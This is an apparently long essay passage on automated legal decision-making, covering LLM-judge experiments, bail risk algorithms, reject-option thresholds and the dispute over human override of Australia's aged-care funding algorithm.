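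It also chose not to automate every call. Umpires still judge each pitch, and a team can challenge calls until it has lost two challenges in a game. If the machine's call differs from the umpire's, the machine's call stands. In the league's 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this arrangement, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation. More fans wanted full automation (23%), but 47% preferred the challenge system.

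Wang and colleagues noticed that fans praised the machine for "correct" calls, even though it applied a different zone from the official one. They conclude that such a system is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. The same seems true of speed cameras. If the limit is 55 but a camera doesn't flag speeds below 60, the limit is in effect 60, at least for drivers who know this.

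The league could do this because it writes the rulebook. A police department or camera contractor needs permission from whoever writes the traffic code before it enforces a different limit. An agency may want to keep its tolerance secret so that drivers don't treat it as the real limit, but it should still have to disclose the figure to whoever authorised the system. Otherwise nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had changed the law.

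### The argument that a person must decide guilt

Settling the tolerance in advance doesn't help a driver who has an unusual reason for speeding. Hartzog and colleagues argue that decisions about guilt should never rest entirely with an automated system. Their argument has three premises, the last of which they leave mostly unstated:

1. No general rule fits every case.
2. A program has to settle every case in advance.
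3. When a rule fits a case badly, a just decision requires someone to adapt it to the circumstances.

It follows that a person must be involved in the decision.

To support the first premise, they quote Plato's *Statesman*, where a speaker argues that people and their actions differ too much for any simple law to be best for everyone at all times. They also give the examples of a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital, and a person under a restraining order who can't get home because the only route crosses a bridge inside the forbidden area. Criminal law often recognises a defence of necessity for such cases, but a sensor that measures speed or location can't detect necessity.

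The first premise is true, but it is also an objection to written law applied by people. Legislatures accept that a rule will fit some cases badly in return for predictability and low cost, as New York did when it made owners liable for red-light violations no matter who was driving. They can also write exceptions for the cases they foresee, such as New York's defence for stolen cars. The first premise is therefore strongest where the penalty is severe and the possible excuses are hard to list.

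The conclusion is also weaker than it first appears, because the article requires human judgement to temper the analysis either in advance or while the machine is working. On a literal reading, a person could satisfy the first option by writing good exceptions into the program. The argument needs the second premise to show that a person must consider each case.

The article adds that people are well suited to adapting laws because laws affect people, while a computer neither gains nor loses from them. This can't be the whole explanation, since judges routinely apply laws that will never affect them personally. For example, a judge who rules on unemployment benefit may never have needed it.

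The second premise described traffic software accurately in 2015, but it doesn't describe a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can respond to situations its developers never considered. If a model is given the phrase "reasonable efforts" and a claimant's explanation that a flood closed the only road to her job interview, it can assess whether the flood excuses her. It may assess her case well or badly, but it applies the standard after the facts are known, which a program cannot do according to the premise.

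The premise still holds in part, because people choose the model, write its instructions and decide what information it receives, all before they know the cases. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* calls the choice of language model "an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, had studied with Matthew Krzus how differently models treat broken contracts. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) as evidence against relying on models in court. Choi found that a model's reading of a legal text could change with the phrasing of the question. An agency that used one model and one prompt for all its cases would therefore have made a general decision in advance, much like the student who chose to count every reading as an offence. The agency's decision would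 be harder to find in the code.

A model also can't take account of facts that are missing from its input. If the record contains only a speed and a number plate, the model can't allow for the passenger being in labour. Neither can a technician looking at a photograph, so replacing the machine with a person wouldn't solve the problem. The driver has to be able to explain, and the explanation has to reach the person or model that decides.

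### Experiments with models as judges

Experiments can test whether models apply the law well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The materials came from a real war crimes case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The experiment had four versions, combining a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that followed or conflicted with precedent.

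Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant did not. The federal judges had shown the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier study had decided more like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but did not succeed.

Legal scholars would call the model a formalist, meaning it follows legal rules strictly. A realist also considers things such as fairness or sympathy, as the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* explains in its report of a lecture by Posner.

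Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). A passenger sued a friend over injuries from a car accident, and the court had to decide which state's law applied. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52% of the time. The judges did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

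This result is strong evidence against the old view that machines should apply rules and people should apply standards. A model that was more than a year old by the end of 2026 applied a legal standard more consistently than federal judges did. Some of the judges' errors under the standard may be debatable, because reasonable people can disagree about the correct answer, but that can't easily explain their errors under the rule.

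Neither experiment tested discretion. Both used legal questions on which sympathy should have had no bearing, so a judge who responded to it was departing from the law. *The Washington Post*, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, observed that the first result could show either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". The answer depends on the legal question. When a judge has to decide which state's law applies, the plaintiff's charm is irrelevant and ignoring it is a merit. A judge choosing a sentence, however, may have a duty to consider the defendant's circumstances, and a decision-maker that never took them into account would be a poor choice for that task. An experiment on sentencing would have to test whether a model can respond to the right circumstances and ignore the wrong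 ones.

The experiments also supplied the facts in writing, but real judges have to decide which witness to believe, and officials have to work out what a confused or incomplete application means.

People also sometimes confuse judging with predicting what judges will do. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast the US Supreme Court's decision in every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects with surprising accuracy, but conventional measures overstated how well they had done. For example, the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so a forecaster who always predicted reversal would score well without reading the briefs. Even a perfect forecast would show only what the judges were going to do, including any mistakes.

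### Ability and authority

Even if a model could make every decision at least as well as the official who now makes it, that alone would not entitle the model to decide. Similarly, a passer-by who knows more about parking law than the traffic warden can't issue a ticket.

*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* points out that much of the work on AI judges assumes a system could reasonably replace a judge if it produced the same decisions and reasons. This is correct only if courts produce nothing else. A trial also gives the parties a hearing before someone who has to answer for the result, and a long record of human decisions can show a legislature where its law is going wrong.

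Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) raises a different objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax, and so would lack the rationale that makes a judicial decision valid. This objection is strongest against systems that output only a verdict. Language models also give reasons, and another person can test whether those reasons support the result. It is harder to establish whether the reasons produced the decision, but the same doubt applies to human judges, whose opinions presumably didn't mention any influence from sympathy for the defendant.

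A simpler reason to keep machines out of discretionary decisions is that the law usually gives the discretion to a person. When a statute allows an official to waive a penalty, the legislature has trusted a person in that office, whom it can question and replace. The official can't pass the power to a contractor without permission, and there is no obvious reason to treat software differently. Administrative law also forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means binding themselves to a fixed policy and refusing to consider exceptions. Software that applies the same criteria to everyone can have the same effect.

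Germany, Finland and Australia have all drawn a legal line near this point, but not in the same place.

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). *Ermessen* is a choice about what to do once a case meets the legal conditions, such as whether to order the owner of an illegal building to demolish it. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is an assessment that the courts largely leave to the authority, such as the marking of an exam. Many vague statutory words, such as "reasonable", involve neither, because German courts normally decide for themselves whether an authority has applied them correctly. The presence of such a word therefore doesn't by itself rule out automation.

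Finland added rules on automated decisions to its own Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a decision if it has determined beforehand that the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official at an employment office could decide whether a claimant's efforts were reasonable, and software could then calculate and issue the payment. The system must follow processing rules that people drew up in advance, which Hartzog and colleagues regard as the weakness of automated decisions. The requirement makes sense once the law has reserved the unusual cases for officials, because anyone can then read the rules and see how the machine will treat the rest. It also leaves little room for a language model to make the decision, however good its judgement.

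Australia's approach is more flexible. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, which the Office of Parliamentary Counsel updated in March 2026, advises government agencies that want new legislation. A system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express authority from parliament. The guidance separates decisions on objective criteria from those that involve judgement, and it gives six examples of the second kind:

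- whether to start an investigation
- whether to grant a licence
- whether someone is a fit and proper person
- whether someone has appropriate qualifications
- whether someone has made reasonable efforts
- whether a course of action is in the public interest

The guidance does not prohibit automating discretionary decisions, but an agency that wants to do so should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department. It can also expect parliamentary committees to ask whether the system might fetter discretion.

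The list combines two kinds of decision that German law distinguishes. Deciding whether to start an investigation is a choice between lawful options. Deciding whether someone has made reasonable efforts means applying a standard, which GPT-5 did well in Posner and Saran's experiment. As models improve, it will be harder to argue that machines can't apply standards well enough to be given these decisions, but the case for reserving choices between lawful options for humans will not weaken, because it never depended on what machines can do.

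Australia also seeks to attribute every automated decision to a named person. Its legislation typically provides that the minister or the head of the agency "is taken to" have made whatever decision the system produces. A claimant then knows whom to hold responsible, but this does not mean that anyone exercised judgement, because the minister will probably never have heard of the case.

None of the three approaches prevents a legislature from removing the discretion and then automating what is left. It could replace "reasonable efforts" with a requirement to apply for 12 jobs a month. That rule would satisfy the German test, and software could check it instantly. Claimants would know exactly what they had to do. But in a town with three employers, some claimants would lose their benefits for failing to do something impossible, and no official would have the power to excuse them.

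## Accuracy: when the machine is the better judge

Much of the case for machine decisions is that human ones are unreliable. Posner and Saran's experiment found inconsistency among federal judges, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, in joint work on the American justice system, describes similar variation in real courts. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. Behavioural scientists call this variation "noise", and it is unfair even if no judge is prejudiced, because a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge is on duty.

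Irrelevant events can influence judges too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release people before trial. Many of them became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The extra detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct.

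People also get tired. An official who has been looking at photographs since eight in the morning is probably less careful by late afternoon, while software applies the same test to every photograph. A faulty program can be consistently wrong, making the same mistake in every similar case. But that mistake is easier to find than one that depends on an official's mood, and a single correction fixes it everywhere.

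### Traffic enforcement without traffic stops

Prejudice can have the most influence where officials choose whom to investigate. Joh's *Discretionless Policing* (2007) argues that automated traffic enforcement could take much of this choice away from the police. Joh was criticizing pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor traffic violation as the legal reason for stopping someone he suspects of something else. Traffic codes are so detailed that an officer can find a reason to stop almost anyone. Joh cites evidence that police stop African American and Latino drivers out of proportion to their numbers, although research suggests that minority drivers don't break traffic laws significantly more than white drivers.

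The US Supreme Court made these stops very hard to challenge in *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes vice officers in Washington, D.C., had stopped two black men, supposedly for turning without signalling and driving off at an unreasonable speed, and arrested them on drug charges. Their department's policy barred plainclothes officers from making ordinary traffic stops. The Court held that the officers' real motive was irrelevant as long as a traffic violation gave them legal grounds to stop the car.

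Joh imagined the same evening with automated enforcement. The federal government was planning a network in which cars would broadcast their speed and other data to roadside receivers. The network would have recorded the two violations, and the driver would have received a ticket in the post. Officers who suspected the men of dealing drugs would have needed evidence of that to stop the car. Joh listed the seven reasons police most often gave for stopping drivers and thought automation could handle six of them, including speeding and vehicle defects. She was unsure about the seventh, seatbelts, which cameras in Queensland and Victoria now check. Police stopped nine million American drivers for speeding in 2002, so even partial automation could prevent many stops.

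This argument depends on machines removing the reason for a stop, so it holds even if they measure speed no better than officers do. The penalty has to reach the driver without a stop, and the police have to cut back their own traffic enforcement, a condition Joh makes explicit. Automating surveillance alone can lead to more stops, because officers go after cars that a plate reader flags, as happened to Denise Green. Police would still have to stop some drivers, such as drunk ones, because a fine in the post would not get them off the road.

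I find no reason to think that automation would remove prejudice from policing as a whole, and Joh does not claim that it would.

Officers would keep their discretion in street encounters and investigations, and prejudice can still influence where cameras are placed. Public opposition is another obstacle, and according to The Appeal's *Key challenges for automated traffic enforcement*, many American communities are retreating from their camera programmes after a backlash.

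### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions offer a more direct test of accuracy. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what terms. The decision depends largely on whether the judge expects the defendant to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Researchers can compare the judge's predictions with an algorithm's.

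The best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), used records from New York City. In one simulation, replacing the judges' choices with an algorithm's reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures strongly support machine decisions, but they come from a simulation, and the data have a large gap.

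When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them (15%) miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm would also have released 800, but only 700 of those were people the judge released. Of those 700, 90 missed court or committed a crime. The judge detained the other 100. The algorithm's failure rate would have been 11% if all 100 had behaved well and 24% if none had, so it could be much better or much worse than the judge.

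Historical data can show whether a machine stricter than the human decision-maker would have been right, but not whether a more lenient one would have been. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it while advising a company that made small loans. If the software would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no such record for loans the officer had refused and the software would have approved. For bail, whether a more lenient machine would be right matters most to anyone who hopes that algorithms will let courts release more people.

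Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between lenient and strict judges who saw similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to pick the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the crime rates. This comparison needs outcomes only for people who were released, so it doesn't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar criminal records. That assumption could be wrong because the judge may have detained them for something the records don't show, such as a threat against a witness.

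### Judges who depart from an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied what happens when judges can reject an algorithm's recommendation. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because more defendants are free. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they used the differences in misconduct between stricter and more lenient judges, who received cases more or less at random. Without these estimates, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, the range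 produced by assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant.

The judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and rejected its recommendations about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

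These findings depend on the estimates for detained defendants, although several other methods gave similar results. New arrests also count as misconduct, and arrests partly reflect where the police are looking. Still, this is good evidence that most of these judges would have made more accurate predictions by following the algorithm.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the machine. A court commissioner there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, commissioners saw a risk score in about half the hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, which made the division essentially random. The score, the Public Safety Assessment,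 uses a defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender. A local formula turns it into a recommendation.

Randomisation solves the problem of unknown outcomes when comparing commissioners who have the score with those who don't. On average, both groups of cases contain the same proportion of people who would behave well if released. If commissioners with the score release fewer of these people, they must require bail from correspondingly more of them. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors without knowing how any particular person would have behaved.

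In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The score did not significantly improve the commissioners' decisions. Following the score alone would probably have been worse, because it would have required bail more often from people who would have behaved well without it. The difference was particularly large for non-white defendants. The score never decided a case by itself in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its performance.

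They also tested how the comparison changes with the relative weight given to the two errors. For missed court dates, the commissioners' decisions were better than the score alone if requiring bail unnecessarily was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to require it from someone who would miss court. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

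Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, also required unnecessary bail more often than the commissioners did. It received only the facts used to calculate the score, so this result is weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would do with the full case file.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, found that the score changed decisions but not outcomes. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, commissioners who saw the score released 45% on a signature, compared with 58% for commissioners who did not see it. Across all defendants, 28% were accused of new crimes with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the score was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones. They also estimate that cash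 bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even excellent predictions would do little to improve outcomes.

Dane County's results may be compatible with those from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two places used different algorithms and the researchers measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations, including where the county had drawn the line between release and bail. An algorithm can rank people well and still make bad recommendations if somebody sets that line in the wrong place.

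Much depends on local practice. The more recent *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a trial of the same score in four Utah counties. This time the judges were harsher than the score. In 52.7% of the cases decided without it, judges required cash bail when the score would have recommended release. Showing them the score reduced the figure to 46.1%.

Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would make any difference. Two people can have the same high score even though bail would keep one out of trouble and have no effect on the other. Utah's judges decided from paper files that the researchers could also read, which made it more plausible to estimate what would have happened under a different decision. Whether judges did better with the score depended on how much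 weight the analysis gave to the harms of bail, new crimes and unnecessary detention. Giving the harm of bail a high weight tended to favour using the score, since the score made decisions more lenient.

Recommendations can influence judges apart from the information they contain. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation risks less blame if the defendant commits a crime. Across the research as a whole, though, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The large gains in the New York simulation remain possible, but courts have not yet achieved them.

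### Which cases to refer to a person

An agency can let the machine decide the clear cases and refer the rest to people. Pattern recognition engineers call this a reject option, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for using it. *Learning with Rejection* gives a modern example, an automated telephone system that passes a caller to a customer representative when a wrong guess would be worse than transferring the call.

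For a legal decision, the rule is to decide automatically only when the expected cost of the machine's error is lower than the cost of referral. That cost includes the reviewer's time and the reviewer's own expected errors. Let p be the probability of a breach, w the cost of a wrongful penalty, m the cost of missing a breach, and r the total cost of referral. As long as referral is cheap enough to be worth using at all, the machine should:

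- dismiss the case if p × m < r, which means p is below r ÷ m
- penalise if (1 − p) × w < r, which means p is above 1 − r ÷ w
- refer the case if p is between these limits

Suppose a wrongful penalty counts as a loss of 10, a missed breach as 1 and a referral as 0.2. The machine then dismisses cases where the probability of a breach is below 0.2, penalises where it is above 0.98 and refers the rest. The table shows the expected loss from each choice.

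| Probability of a breach | Dismiss | Penalise | Refer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.00 | 0.20 | Dismiss |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.20 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Refer |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Penalise |

If the loss from a wrongful penalty is set at 100 and the other losses stay the same, the upper limit rises to 0.998, so a case with a probability of 0.99 now goes to a person. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because dismissing a case can't lead to a wrongful penalty. More serious penalties therefore call for more human review of cases the machine would otherwise punish, but not of cases it would dismiss.

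Keeping the referral cost at 0.2 assumes that the reviewer becomes more careful as the stakes rise. Suppose half of that cost came from a 1% chance that the reviewer would impose a wrongful penalty. If a wrongful penalty costs 100, that chance alone adds 1 to the referral cost, which is as much as the cost of letting someone who is certainly guilty go. Referring cases to this reviewer would never be worthwhile, and the machine should dismiss any case with a probability of guilt below about 0.99. Human review is therefore not enough for a high-stakes decision unless the reviewer is accurate.

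The rule also helps explain why Queensland pays people to check photographs of so many innocent drivers. Only about 1 flag in 24 led to a fine, and with the costs in the example, the machine would dismiss a case that weak. If every flag had the same 1-in-24 chance, review would be worthwhile only if missing an offence cost at least 24 times as much as a review. That ratio seems reasonable when the offence can kill someone and the first check is a look at a photograph.

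Bail is harder because a reviewer can't check a photograph to see what a defendant will do next month. Referring a case to a judge helps only if the judge has useful knowledge that the algorithm lacks. In the mid-Atlantic city, a referral to a typical judge would have made the decision worse, though one of the best judges would probably have improved it.

### Probabilities, costs and who bears the errors

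The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a machine assigns a probability of 0.98 to a large group of cases, about 98% should be real breaches. An overconfident machine might report 0.99 when the true figure is 0.90. In the first example, it would then impose the penalty at an expected cost of 1, five times the cost of referral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate limits for different classes of data.

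Checking calibration takes many cases when the limit is high. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 2 in 1,000 automatic penalties are wrong, an agency would have to check a random sample of about 1,500 and find no errors. It would also need a reliable way to establish the truth, which is possible for a number plate but much harder for a prediction about someone in jail.

Someone also has to decide how much worse it is to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free. The ratio of 10 to 1 matches the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, but it can't be derived mathematically. A legislature or public authority should set the ratio openly, because it determines how many innocent people the system will punish.

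Even with the right costs, an average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.98 to 1,000 cases and 980 are real breaches, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But 9 of the 20 errors are among 900 ordinary cars, and 11 are among 100 vans whose cabins are hard to photograph. The risk of a wrongful penalty is 11% for the van drivers and 1% for the car drivers. Penalising a van driver has an expected cost of 1.1, so the machine should refer those cases. The agency can find this out only by checking the two groups separately.

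The people who benefit from automation may not be the ones harmed by its mistakes. D'Amour points out that a bad loan mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongly refused loan mainly hurts the applicant. A lender that counts only its own losses will refuse too many people. Similarly, an agency that saves money on reviewers has little reason to notice the time that innocent people spend contesting its penalties.

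Adding up costs also doesn't account for how errors are distributed. Ten wrongful fines can do more harm to one person than to ten people if the tenth means that she can't pay her rent. Human errors are often scattered, because the next official may notice what the last one missed, but a machine with an outdated record can penalise the same person every time she drives past.

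## Who has the last word when human and machine disagree

Even if an agency knows how often its software and its officials make mistakes, it still has to settle cases in which they disagree. An override is the power to make one decision stand over another, and either the human or the machine can have it. In baseball's challenge system, the machine has it. Legal processes allocate this power in four main ways.

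**The machine advises.** The official can ignore the advice, as the bail commissioners in Dane County could ignore the risk score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, but only if they had independent reasons for the sentence.

**The machine decides unless a person objects.** German tax offices can issue an income tax assessment with no official involved. Under the tax code, anything the taxpayer writes in a free-text field on the return is a reason for an official to handle the case.

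**The machine decides, and nobody at that step may change the result.** Australia has used this arrangement since November 2025 to set funding for older people's care at home. An applicant can ask for a review afterwards, but the official who met her can't correct the result.

**A person decides, but the machine can block the decision.** American courts and licensing authorities make some drunk drivers install an ignition interlock, which tests the driver's breath and stops the car from starting if it detects too much alcohol. The same arrangement can restrain officials, for example if a license-plate-reader database blocks any search without a valid case number.

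The Australian arrangement gives the machine the most power, and it has led to a year of political conflict.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home, the Australian government's home-care programme, has eight main funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An assessor interviews the older person, for up to three hours in a complex case, and records the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then sets the funding level, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority. An official known as an assessment delegate issues the decision.

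According to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the funding algorithm first assesses what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar cases.

*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that before the launch, the department told assessors they would be able to override the result. By 1 November 2025, they could do so only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. If they recommended continuing support at home, they had to accept the level the algorithm assigned. The software apparently still had an override function, which required a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and follow up with organisations whose assessors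 used it outside the permitted cases.

The government's main argument was fairness. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told a Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often received "vastly different outcomes", depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports his evidence that about 20–25% of home-care packages in 2024–25 were approved at level four, then the highest level, but up to 60% were in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had been given more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds.

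Differences in the people applying could explain some of the gap between jurisdictions, but the gap is large enough to make inconsistency a reasonable worry. We also can't assume that assessors would improve on the algorithm, because judges often made worse predictions when they departed from a bail algorithm.

Critics doubt that the algorithm is good enough to have the final say. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, explains why in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. The best way to build such a tool would be to assess many people, record the care they received and find out whether it led to good results. Swerissen found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. The tool also combines 11 separate clinical measures, each with its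 own errors. Placing someone one funding level too high or too low can change their funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

The algorithm also gives consistent funding only to people whose recorded answers are alike. Assessors still choose those answers, and they conduct about 24% of assessments by phone. Two assessors who would once have chosen different funding levels for the same woman may now record different answers about how well she walks.

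The trials also did not settle whether the human decision could safely be removed. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, mainly to judge whether they were suitable for building a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without direct effects on funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

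### What the review figures can't tell

Liao reports that people asked the department to review 989 of the tool's decisions between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 requests in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The later figure covers only about seven months, so the monthly rate was roughly ten times as high.

By early June, the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

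| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

These figures could make the tool look very bad or very good, depending on the denominator. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they either affirmed or changed, but only 22% of all requests they finalised. The 132 changed decisions would be a tiny share of all assessments if the volume was similar to 2024–25, when there were more than 200,000.

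None of these percentages measures the tool's error rate. As with New York's traffic fines, many people with a good case may never ask for a review, or may miss the 28-day deadline. People who received too much funding have little reason to ask. The 215 people who withdrew may have accepted the original decision, given up or died.

A changed decision doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm was wrong. The assessor may have entered a wrong answer, or the applicant may have supplied new evidence. An affirmed decision may show only that the department followed its own rules. If those rules give too little weight to dementia, for example, a reviewer who has to apply them will repeat the mistake.

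To estimate the error rate, the department would need a random sample of all assessments, including those nobody disputed. Experienced clinicians could assess the same people without seeing the algorithm's result. The clinicians would sometimes disagree with one another, so the department would also have to track what happened to people at each level of funding.

### The fight over a human override

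The government first made narrow changes. On 3 June 2026, it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. It then added an escalation pathway for complex cases. Assessors using it could change the information in the system, but the algorithm would still set the funding.

The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that assessors had been unable to edit an assessment after finalising it, but that from 29 June delegates would be able to send it back for correction and compare the original result with the revised one. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change "a potential workaround" that saved the department from admitting a problem.

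The opposition's health spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, wanted to restore the override by law. Her bill would let a qualified assessor change the algorithm's result and require decision notices to explain how the tool had been used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the result was wrong could ask for a reassessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July against the votes of the governing Labor party (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). To become law, it also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

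The aged care minister, Sam Rae, responded by promising that the government would develop its own form of human oversight, according to Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. In August the Senate nonetheless backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, as People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments* reports.

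On 7 September, the independent Australian MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on automated decisions across the federal government. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she objects that the government's fix for aged care applies only to cases that are "clearly incorrect". Her bill would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and a power to override them. It would also require agencies to disclose where they use automation, and create a fast right to review. She wants these rules in place before similar problems arise elsewhere. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (Robodebt was Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme), the national disability insurance scheme is introducing automated tools to determine who is eligible and how much support they get.

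Much depends on what "clearly incorrect" means. If it means that the result doesn't follow from the algorithm's rules, the fix will catch software faults and data errors. If it means that the funding is plainly wrong for the person, an official could also correct cases that the rules handle badly, which are what critics of the tool mostly worry about.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers produced results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

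The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The investigation supports an override but does not show how often assessors would need one, because it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct.

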